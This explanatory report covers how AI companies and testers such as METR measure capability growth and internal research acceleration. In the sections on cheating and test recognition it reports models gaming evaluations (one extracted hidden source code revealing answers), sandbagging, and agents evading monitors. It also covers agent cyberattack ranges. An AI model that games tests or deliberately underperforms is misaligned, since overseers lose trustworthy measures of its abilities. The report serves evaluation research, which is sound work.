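One way to postpone saturation is to score how much an agent improves something. Anthropic gives its models a working program that trains a small language model on ordinary processors, and asks them to make the program run as fast as possible. The company estimated that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 achieved about 16.5 times in November 2025.

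The models had passed the human reference point by a wide margin, and the test could still show which model was better. But a 16-fold speed-up of one program does not make research 16 times faster. If researchers spend a tenth of their time on this sort of optimisation, and AI reduces that time to nothing, their work takes only 10 per cent less time.

A newer test uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. The Decoder reported in *METR introduces a new metric* that volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024, in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement took a person about 16 hours, or $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then let six models work from a recent record, each with up to $10,000 for computing and running costs. METR's metric, the expenditure horizon,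 is the budget at which an agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget and the human is better value above it.

The six horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random variation. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1 and 1.5 per cent. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70 per cent of the AI ideas could go into the project in principle, though many were unoriginal. The human cost is a rough estimate from two contributors and an AI model, so the dollar figures could be well off. The method's clear advantage for an executive is that it gives the result in dollars, like a budget. If the horizon rises from $3,000 to $300,000, agents have become cheaper than hiring someone for a fairly large research project.

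METR already uses a smaller version of the contest before a model's release. For its preliminary assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks, including a "budget" speedrun and a set of conceptual arguments for the model to judge. METR was assessing whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and did not check compliance with Anthropic's own thresholds.

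Another new design brings back human participants. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script using a randomly assigned model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. The study compares a newer model with an older one, so measuring the gain over working without AI would require a third group.

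#### Research judgement

All of these tests have answers that a computer can check. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents were strongest on that kind of work. MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and the research institute Epoch AI, requires agents to rebuild complex programs without seeing the original code. Agents could complete some that would take a person weeks. Agents did much worse on tasks that needed strategic judgement.

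For its November update, METR tested this weakness by asking models to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then judged. According to Newsroom America, the researchers found none of them useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

Tests of research judgement may be the most important ones for a company monitoring automated research to repeat. Agents that can carry out any experiment but can't choose a good one still depend on people for direction, so the number of good researchers limits how much faster the work can go. A clear improvement in judgement would remove that limit, which would justify telling senior executives even if scores on every coding benchmark stayed flat. But these tests are slow and expensive, because experts have to read each answer and may disagree about it.

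### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or agents practise attacks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses ranges to find out whether an agent can carry out an entire intrusion. Besides finding a flaw like those in the invented company's 80 programs, an intruder has to explore the network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and recover from mistakes.

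The institute's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly two working days. In August 2024 GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps. By February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with the same limit on how much text it could process, and went much further with a higher limit. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, in three of ten attempts.

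Because the institute counts steps, an executive could have seen progress long before any model completed the whole attack. A test that recorded only complete attacks would have shown zero for every model until the first success in April 2026. The drawback of counting steps is that they are not equally hard. A model can remain stuck at step 9 for a year, then complete the next ten soon after it gets past that obstacle.

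A cyber range is closer to the harm that companies worry about than any benchmark of questions or isolated flaws. The institute's range was still easier than a real target, because it had no active defenders and agents were not penalized for setting off alarms. Success therefore shows that a model could probably take over a small, poorly defended network once it was inside. To learn about well-defended systems, which OpenAI's thresholds concern, a company would have to add monitoring and staff who respond. These additions would also let the range measure further progress, now that a model has completed the simpler version.

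### One score from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines dozens of benchmarks into one score per model. Averaging them would not work, because companies test different models on different benchmarks, and a model tested only on easy ones would look brilliant. Epoch instead uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who sat different papers. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together:

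expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The curve has the same shape as METR's, but METR bases a task's difficulty on human working time, while Epoch infers a benchmark's difficulty from how models score on it. Epoch's scale has no natural unit, so Epoch fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

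Two invented benchmarks show why the index can remain useful after the tests in it saturate. Suppose the easy one has a difficulty of 120 and the hard one 150, and *a* is 0.1 for both. A model with a capability of 140 would score 88 per cent on the easy benchmark and 27 per cent on the hard one. A model at 155 would score 97 and 62 per cent. The easy benchmark is almost saturated, so its score rises by only 9 points, but the score on the hard one rises by 35, and the fit places the second model 15 points above the first. When the hard benchmark also saturates, Epoch can add a harder one and put it on the same scale, provided some models have been tested on both.

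A company can therefore follow the slope of the index, in points per year, for much longer than it can follow any single test. A steeper slope means that general capability is growing faster, but does not by itself show why, since a company might have bought more computers or hired more people. The slope is also hard to interpret in terms of danger, though the time horizon helps a little. Naam reports a rule of thumb that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon, at least among the models METR has measured.

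A single index score hides uneven progress. If a model improves a great deal at hacking and slightly at everything else, its score will rise only slightly, and a company that relied on the index would miss the improvement in hacking. The index can also overstate what a model can do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of the index.

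Anthropic calculates its own version of Epoch's index from internal test scores. The main difference is that it includes unreleased models. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes three of them as better than any model the public had seen. Including unreleased models makes Anthropic's index a better early indicator than Epoch's, which can include a model only once outsiders have results for it. Anthropic's index is also much harder to check, because outsiders cannot repeat the calculation without the scores.

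The choice of models can change the conclusion. METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were growing about twice as fast as before rests partly on this index. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the same growth rate before and after. That reading no longer fits when the internal models are included. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matched the points quite well.

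If benchmark scores jump once by ten points on a trend of 20 points a year, every later capability arrives six months earlier than planned, but the time between one capability and the next stays the same. If the slope doubles, that time is halved. A company that sets an alert threshold on the slope should write down beforehand which models count, what date the comparison starts from and how many new models it needs before it calls a change real. Otherwise the people preparing the graph could make these choices to get the result they want.

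### Which indicator to use for which decision

The indicators differ in how much room they have left, how quickly they produce a result and how closely they resemble the harm.

| Indicator | Range left | Cost and speed | Closeness to the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Little above 16 hours on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite; longer tasks since November 2026 | Human timing is very expensive; each new model takes one to two weeks | Moderate for automated research, low for weapons |
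| CORE-Bench | None for strong models | Cheap and automatic | Low; it covers one routine part of research |
| Training-code speed-up | No fixed maximum | Cheap and automatic | Moderate; one narrow research skill |
| NanoGPT expenditure horizon | Large | Up to $10,000 per run, and gains need checking | Fairly high; real improvements to a public project |
| Tests of research judgement | Large | Slow; experts mark the answers | High for fully automated research |
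| Cyber range | Little on the simplest networks, more with defenders | Expensive to build, moderate to run | High for cyberattacks |
| Capabilities index | Renewable with harder benchmarks | Very cheap once the scores exist | Low; it measures general ability |

Cheap indicators are the most practical to use regularly, while those that measure harm most directly are slow. This suits the tiered programme that the Frontier Model Forum describes. A company can update its capabilities index for every checkpoint within a day or so of getting the scores, and use an unexpected rise to decide when to pay for a cyber range or a panel of experts. The index should never be the only trigger, since it can miss a jump in one field. A short automated test for each threat can catch some of the jumps that the index misses.

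The time horizon is most useful for planning, because executives understand hours of work better than points on an index. It is less useful for a decision due within days, because an evaluation takes one to two weeks and METR has no obligation to measure every model. A company can run similar tasks itself, but its results will be comparable with METR's only if it uses the same tasks, number of attempts and human completion times.

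Companies also need to replace tests before they saturate. They have to run the old test and its successor side by side on several models, or they won't know which score on the new test corresponds to the old alert threshold. Scores on CORE-Bench rose from 21 to 95 per cent in 15 months, so a company that starts work on a replacement when models reach 80 per cent will probably be too late.

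## Measuring how much AI speeds up the company's own research

A high score on CORE-Bench shows that a model can rerun the code behind a published paper by itself, but not whether a company's researchers use the model for that, how long they spend checking the results, or whether rerunning code had been slowing them down. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) likewise says that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies.

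Anthropic's training-code test has the same limit. Claude Mythos Preview reached a speed-up of about 52 times in April 2026, but Anthropic notes that the figure depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

A company can measure three things inside its own research. The extent of automation is the share of the work that AI does. Uplift is how much more people get done with AI than without it. Research acceleration, in this section, is how much faster the company's AI progress is than it would be without AI. A lot of automation can produce little uplift if engineers spend the hours they save reading the AI's code. Even when uplift is large, there can be little acceleration if researchers are waiting for computers to finish their experiments.

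### Why a tenfold gain on part of the work shrinks

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the overall gain when only part of a job gets faster:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)

Here *p* is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, *k* is how many times faster that part becomes, and *S* is how many times faster the whole job becomes. If a research project used to take 100 hours and AI makes 80 of those hours of work ten times faster, that part now takes 8 hours and the rest still takes 20. The project takes 28 hours in total, so it is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 20 hours would remain, so the project would be only five times faster.

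With the same tenfold gain, raising the automated share from 80 to 90 per cent increases the overall speed-up from 3.6 to 5.3, and automating the final 10 per cent increases it to 10. A company whose researchers still do one slow task by hand may therefore have high automation but modest acceleration for a long time, then speed up greatly when AI takes over that task. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that this last step might barely change the automation figures.

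The *p* in the formula is a share of time, which is easy to confuse with a share of code. Suppose engineers spend 30 per cent of their time writing code, and AI makes 80 per cent of that writing ten times faster. AI then speeds up work that took only 24 per cent of their time, so they work about 1.3 times as fast overall. AI also creates work. If the 100-hour project needs 10 extra hours of checking, it takes 38 hours and the speedup falls from 3.6 times to 2.6 times. At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck as staff produced more code.

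### What a company can count

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking automated AI research and its effects. Some are familiar benchmarks and alignment tests. The table covers the main metrics that depend on people or company records.

| Metric | What it counts | Who holds the data | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials of people and AI | Results of people alone, AI alone and both together on the same research tasks | Whoever runs the trial, inside or outside the company | The gap depends on the tasks and on how skilled the people are |
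| Staff surveys | Researchers' own estimates of their speed-up, by type of task | The company | Estimates are subjective, and people forget help with tasks they no longer think of as theirs |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on coding, designing experiments, directing AI and checking its work | The company, once it has tracking software | Hours do not show quality or mental effort, and priorities change |
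| AI in major decisions | AI's part in launching training runs, dividing up compute and releasing models | The managers who sign off | Staff may play down AI's part, and the count ignores whether the decision was good |
| Headcount | Researchers by team and seniority | The personnel department; outsiders can estimate it from LinkedIn | Funding and the job market also change it |
| Use of compute | The split between training, experiments, in-house agents and customers | The infrastructure team; outsiders can make rough estimates from spending | Customer demand and cheaper methods also change the split |
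| Capital share | Compute costs as a percentage of all research spending | The finance department | One large training run raises it |
| Permission lists | Actions that AI may take, and the approval each one needs | The teams that control access | Staff may grant exceptions or approve requests without reading them |
| Defects | The share of AI-produced work with errors, by level of review | The company, if it labels AI-written work | Checks designed for human mistakes may miss the AI's |
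| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | The monitoring team | A model that evades detection lowers the count |

Executives will learn more from several of these measures together than from any one. Suppose a company spends $2 billion a year on compute for research and $1 billion on everything else, mainly staff, so its capital share is 67 per cent. If it then spends $2 billion more on a larger training run, the share rises to 80 per cent, although AI does no more of the research than before. The split of compute would show that the extra money went on training and that the share used by AI agents had fallen. Headcount can also mislead. Human work can become more valuable as long as AI cannot do all of it, so a company might keep hiring researchers until shortly before it stops needing them.

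Chan and colleagues also want companies to compare how much AI speeds up their safety teams with how much it speeds up the teams that make models more capable. An average speed-up of two could mean that both kinds of research have doubled in pace, or that safety work has hardly changed. In the second case the company would have less time to prepare safeguards, but the average would not show this.

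Most of these metrics are lagging indicators, since they record automation that has already happened. They are also hard for outsiders to check. A company might understate its automation because it fears government intervention, or publish only the figures that appeal to investors. Outside access helps, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the more sensitive figures in confidence, possibly as totals for the whole industry.

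### What CSET's workshop recommended

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a workshop on the same problem with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) sorted the resulting indicators by value and ease of collection in *When AI Builds AI*. They rated three highly on both: the length of task AI can complete, direct measurements of research progress, and researchers' own impressions. They also considered the size and sophistication of the tasks staff delegate to AI especially valuable, though harder to collect.

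Another easy indicator is how many months the model a company uses in-house is ahead of the best one it has released. If that lead grows from two months to eight, outsiders' benchmarks of released models will lag the company's in-house capabilities by six more months.

Even good data may not settle how fast automation will go. Some participants expected AI to overcome one bottleneck after another, speeding up progress each time. Others expected progress to depend on tasks that AI could not do, or on new kinds of human work that kept appearing. The first group can blame poor tools when a model fails at something simple, and the second can say that any task AI takes over was unusually easy to specify. Researchers' daily work may be better evidence. If they keep finding new tasks that AI cannot take on, that supports the slower view, but a company that tracks only hours saved will not find out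 about those tasks.

The workshop did not settle on strong policy recommendations, so Toner and colleagues present options. Companies could disclose the main indicators, giving sensitive details to government and a general account to the public. This disclosure could be compulsory, but some participants with government experience said that companies already shared a good deal informally, and that their lawyers might restrict this sharing if disclosure became a legal duty. Governments could also protect employees who report dangerous but legal activity. Toner and colleagues are firmer about risk management for internal use of models, which they call crucial and want better practices for.

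### The share of code that AI writes

Companies most often quote the share of their code that AI writes. At Anthropic, the share was in the low single digits before the company previewed its coding agent Claude Code in February 2025, and more than 80 per cent in May 2026. At Google, AI wrote more than a quarter of new code in October 2024. By the end of 2025 the share was 50 per cent, according to the Alphabet earnings call that Chan and colleagues cite.

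These percentages measure slightly different things, so a ranking of Anthropic and Google would partly reflect how each counts. Google's figure is for new code. Anthropic's is for lines merged into its production code that it can attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given a higher figure, 90 per cent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The production-code figure is conservative, because the company cannot trace every line Claude wrote and other software generated some of the remaining lines.

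The share of code written by AI was a useful indicator while it was low, because it showed that engineers had adopted the tools. Above 80 per cent, it has little room to rise and can approach 100 per cent without any change in the speed of research. At that point, a better measure for executives is how much of the code people still have to correct. Anthropic tracks this through its staff's Claude Code sessions. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counts as successful if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction, but another copy of Claude judges whether it did.

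### Anthropic's index of research that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company reviewed internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated research and development tasks by how much of each the AI did. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index as a prototype.

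The ratings use Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains the two levels that matter most at present. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

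The 26 per cent measures automation, and Amdahl's law gives an idea of the speedup it might bring. If it is a share of working time and supervision takes no time, automating it makes the work as a whole only 1.35 times as fast. The work at AL3 may matter more. If that makes up another 64 per cent of working time and goes 1.5 times as fast as it did without AI, the overall speedup is about 1.9 times. The 1.5 is invented, but the example shows that the share Claude "leads" can be a poor guide to how much faster the company works.

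The index also depends heavily on how the company divides its work into tasks. If Claude leads 26 of every 100 tasks, but those tasks would take people half as long as the average task, it leads only 13 per cent of the work by time. Splitting long projects into smaller tasks would change the index even if the research stayed the same.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. A model might rate work like its own too highly. If the rating model changed between February and August, some of the increase could come from that change. A company can reduce both problems by having staff rate a random sample blind and by using the same model to rate every month's records.

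An earlier Anthropic test shows how useful such a check can be. The company took 129 moments at which a researcher had led a session in an unhelpful direction, and asked its models what they would have done next. A Claude model that could see how each session ended rated Opus 4.5's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent of the time. Because Anthropic had deliberately picked moments at which the researchers chose badly, these figures don't show that the models match researchers overall. On 127 moments at which the researcher's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. That makes it less likely that the judge simply favoured AI suggestions, and it suggests that the models still rarely improve on researchers' good decisions.

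Anthropic published figures on oversight and compute alongside the index. In August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and a monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of their decisions. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a human. The low blocking rate could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed decisions it should have blocked, so an executive would also need to know how often the monitor catches deliberate test attacks. Safety work used about 6 per cent of the research compute in a sample week in July.

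### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI has set itself milestones instead of publishing an index. On 6 September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. OpenAI aims to reach its next milestone, an automated AI researcher, by March 2028.

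AI agents still need a lot of help. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Agents therefore completed less than half of the successful tasks unaided, and an even smaller share of all the tasks they attempted. For example, if 70 per cent of tasks succeed and people intervene in half of those, agents complete only 35 per cent of all tasks by themselves.

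How much this reduces the uplift depends on the kind of help the AI needs. A researcher who spends five minutes correcting a six-hour task still saves most of a day, but one who has to watch the whole task to catch mistakes saves much less. OpenAI would show the time saved more clearly by reporting the human minutes per completed task as well as the share of tasks with an intervention. The intern is some way from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach that point safely.

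### What developers believed and what the clock showed

The simplest way to measure uplift is to ask people how much faster AI makes them. METR tested such estimates in a randomized trial in 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI tools. When AI was allowed, most programmers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

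The programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI. They had expected it to cut their working time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent.

The slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025 and is now out of date. It was also measured on programmers who knew their projects well, and they have less to gain from help than newcomers do. The gap between how much the programmers thought the tools helped and the measured result still matters, because companies continue to rely on staff estimates.

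METR began a follow-up later in 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. With AI, programmers from the first trial needed about 18 per cent less time and new recruits about 4 per cent less, though both estimates were also consistent with no effect. The estimates probably understated the speedup. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and between 30 and 50 per cent said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it, so the trial lost some of the tasks on which AI helped most. METR decided to change the design, and its newer study of a fixed research task avoids the problem by giving every participant some model.

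Staff estimates at Anthropic are much higher than anything these trials found. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that Mythos Preview raised their output to about four times what it would be without AI, on the kind of projects they would have had anyway. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, and METR (2026) had found an earlier staff survey, in the company's February risk report, to be weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess of about 1.55 times, or 1.75 for research engineering alone, measured as how much faster the same people would have to work to match the help they get from AI.

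Amdahl's law helps to judge between these numbers. For a group to work four times as fast, AI must remove at least 75 per cent of the time the group's work used to take, compared with at least 35 per cent for it to work 1.55 times as fast. The lower figure is easier to believe as an average because code review is already a bottleneck and people still choose the problems, but some individuals may well gain much more.

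### More output than useful results

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it doesn't account for the quality of the code. The increase in code is twice the increase in output that staff reported in March, and about five times the gain Redwood's author estimated. The three figures cover different groups and periods, but they suggest that much of the extra code adds little.

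The same thing seems to be happening elsewhere. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, recorded about a billion code changes in 2025 and by mid-2026 was on course for about 14 billion a year. People are probably not getting 14 times as much useful software.

Part of the explanation is that AI makes low-value work quick enough to be worth doing. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that they would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would probably never have assigned an engineer to them for four years, so counting that time as labour saved would overstate what the company gained. Its staff also now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

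Research results can also be worth less than they first appear. Anthropic gave a team of agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 per cent meant that the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100 per cent meant that it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23 per cent in about a week. The agents reached 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute. But the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. An index of automation would rate this project as a great success for AI, but the project would be less useful to the model teams than that rating suggests.

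Todd similarly concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers across the field noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

To find out whether the extra work is improving its models, a company has to measure the results of its research more directly. Chan and colleagues and the CSET workshop both include compute efficiency as one option, meaning the amount of computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If that amount used to halve every twelve months and now halves every six, the company's methods are improving twice as fast, however much code its staff produce.

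Compute efficiency can rise for reasons other than AI, such as the company hiring more researchers or running more experiments. It can also rise because the company trains larger models. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs with 30 times the compute. The company should compare its old and new methods at the same scale, and record how many researchers and how much experimental compute it used in each period. If efficiency rises faster than those inputs can explain, AI is a likely reason, and the rise is worth reporting to senior executives even if the share of AI-written code has not changed.

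## How reliable the measurements are

A confidence interval for a capability test shows only how much the result might have changed if the testers had picked other tasks of the same kind. It does not account for cheating, broken tasks, weak elicitation or a model that holds back. Depending on the error, a model can look more or less capable than it is, and the difference can equal a year or more of progress.

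### Too few hard tasks

METR estimated the 50 per cent time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of that range is 6.5 times the bottom, or about 2.7 doublings, which is almost eleven months of progress if horizons double every four months.

The interval is wide because METR has few tasks that are hard enough. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in the suite take a person 16 hours or more. If a model solves three of five such tasks, its true success rate on such work could be from about 15 to 95 per cent. Rerunning the model on the same five tasks would not narrow that range much, because it might do better or worse on five others.

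A shortage of hard tasks can make an estimate too high or too low, but it affects the upper end of the interval more. The interval around Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

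Adding long tasks reduces this error. In January 2026 METR more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, which significantly narrowed the intervals for recent models. A week earlier, in a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) had reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The researcher who wrote the note, and who had helped to lead the original study, said he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

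Comparisons between models are a little more reliable than individual scores, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so a favourable selection of tasks raises all their scores. Even so, the note advises against caring whether a new model is 10 or 20 per cent ahead of the last one.

The human times also introduce errors. METR ignores failed human attempts, which makes tasks look shorter than they are and lowers the horizons. It also uses the geometric mean, which lowers them further, since an ordinary mean would give times about 25 per cent longer. On the other hand, the best engineers at AI companies would be faster than the people METR timed, so using their times would lower the horizons. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the people METR timed were a very small and biased sample of its own peers.

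Most of these choices move every model's horizon in the same direction, so they have little effect on the growth rate. The times for the longest tasks are an exception, and most of them are estimates. If those estimates are too high, the newest models' horizons are inflated more than those of older models, and progress seems to speed up when it hasn't.

### Cheating, and how testers count it

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted such runs.

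| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. That is about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. A company with an alert threshold of 40 hours would not escalate under METR's usual rule but would under either of the other two.

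Counting cheating as failure understates the ability of a model that could have done the task without cheating. Counting it as success overstates the model's skill at the task, although finding a way around the rules may be evidence of skill at hacking. Excluding runs with cheating left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. From these it judged that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones and would not enable fully automated AI research. That conclusion may well be right, but it rests partly on scores from the company whose model was being assessed.

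Undetected cheating always raises the score. In its study of companies' internal models in early 2026, METR found that agents had cheated in some of the apparently successful runs on long tasks. The main remedy is to read the records of successful runs as well as failed ones, and to repeat the test after closing any loophole. METR suspects that the wording of prompts and instructions also affects how often models cheat. It has published MALT, a collection of examples of cheating and deliberate underperformance, which testers can use to check whether their detectors work. Testers should also decide how to count runs in which the model cheated before they see any results. If another reasonable rule would put the model on the other side of a threshold, the executive needs to see the scores under both rules.

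### The software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve, run by the ARC Prize Foundation. On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on it with the foundation's standard harness, or scaffold, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that had features OpenAI designed to manage context (what the model keeps in view during a long task). The foundation reported both scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

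The foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the figure for comparing companies' models, since every model can run in the standard harness. The higher score is a better guide to what Astra can do in practice, because staff and attackers will use whatever software works best. That score can still mislead if the tailored harness helps with one benchmark and little else.

A company that improves its harness between models can easily credit the new model with gains that came from the harness. Suppose last year's model scored 30 per cent in the old harness and this year's scores 65 per cent in the new one. If last year's model gets 55 per cent in the new harness, the harness accounts for 25 of the 35 points. The company can find this out only by rerunning the old model, which is a small burden compared with the consequences of a wrong decision about the new one.

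### Faulty and leaked tasks

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, has 500 problems. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 that models often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them (about 82) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly could therefore lose up to 16 percentage points.

The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises their scores. Faulty tests lower the score of a model that works out its own solutions, but a model that remembers the accepted answer can pass even those tests, so the two errors don't cancel out. As scores approach the maximum, they may therefore increasingly reflect memorization. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer usefully measured coding ability, and in September Epoch AI rated it "Flawed".

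Companies can find faulty tasks by asking specialists to check the ones that every model fails. They can limit leaks by keeping tasks private and writing some new ones after a model's training data cutoff. A much lower score on the new tasks than on equally hard old ones suggests that the model had already seen the old ones.

Even a few broken tasks can ruin a test of high reliability. If 2 per cent of tasks are broken, no model can legitimately score above 98 per cent, and METR would estimate every model's 99 per cent time horizon as zero. METR thinks measuring that horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with errors in far fewer than 1 per cent of them. METR cannot yet supply this figure to executives who want it before letting agents work unchecked.

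### Under-elicitation

Weak elicitation lowers scores. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute raised the amount of text that agents could process in its cyber ranges from 10 million to 100 million tokens (words or parts of words). Performance improved by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker would need money to do the same, but no particular skill.

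Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss model in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes the work. Even that version scored below o3, another OpenAI model, which the company had judged to be below its High level. METR reviewed the method in October 2025. A low score after this fine-tuning is far more reassuring than one without it, because outsiders with the weights would have to outdo OpenAI's own specialists to make the model more dangerous.

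Testers can also get a low result by testing an unfinished model. AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* points out that METR tested a version of Mythos Preview from February or March, while Anthropic launched a later one on 7 April. The launch version did substantially better on some of the UK institute's cyber tests. Its score on Anthropic's capabilities index suggested a time horizon of about 40 hours, but METR's suite had too few long tasks to check this.

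The Frontier Model Forum also advises testers to ask each question in several ways, since a model may answer one wording and not another. Plotting an agent's score against the effort or compute spent is a useful check. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is a lower bound, and the result sheet should describe it as one.

### Models that recognise a test

More effort from the testers may not be enough if a model can tell it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models records of tests and of ordinary use and asked which were which. Shown one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing.

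A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, or may deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous skill, which researchers call sandbagging. Either would make the model look safer than it is, although recognising a test does not by itself change a model's behaviour.

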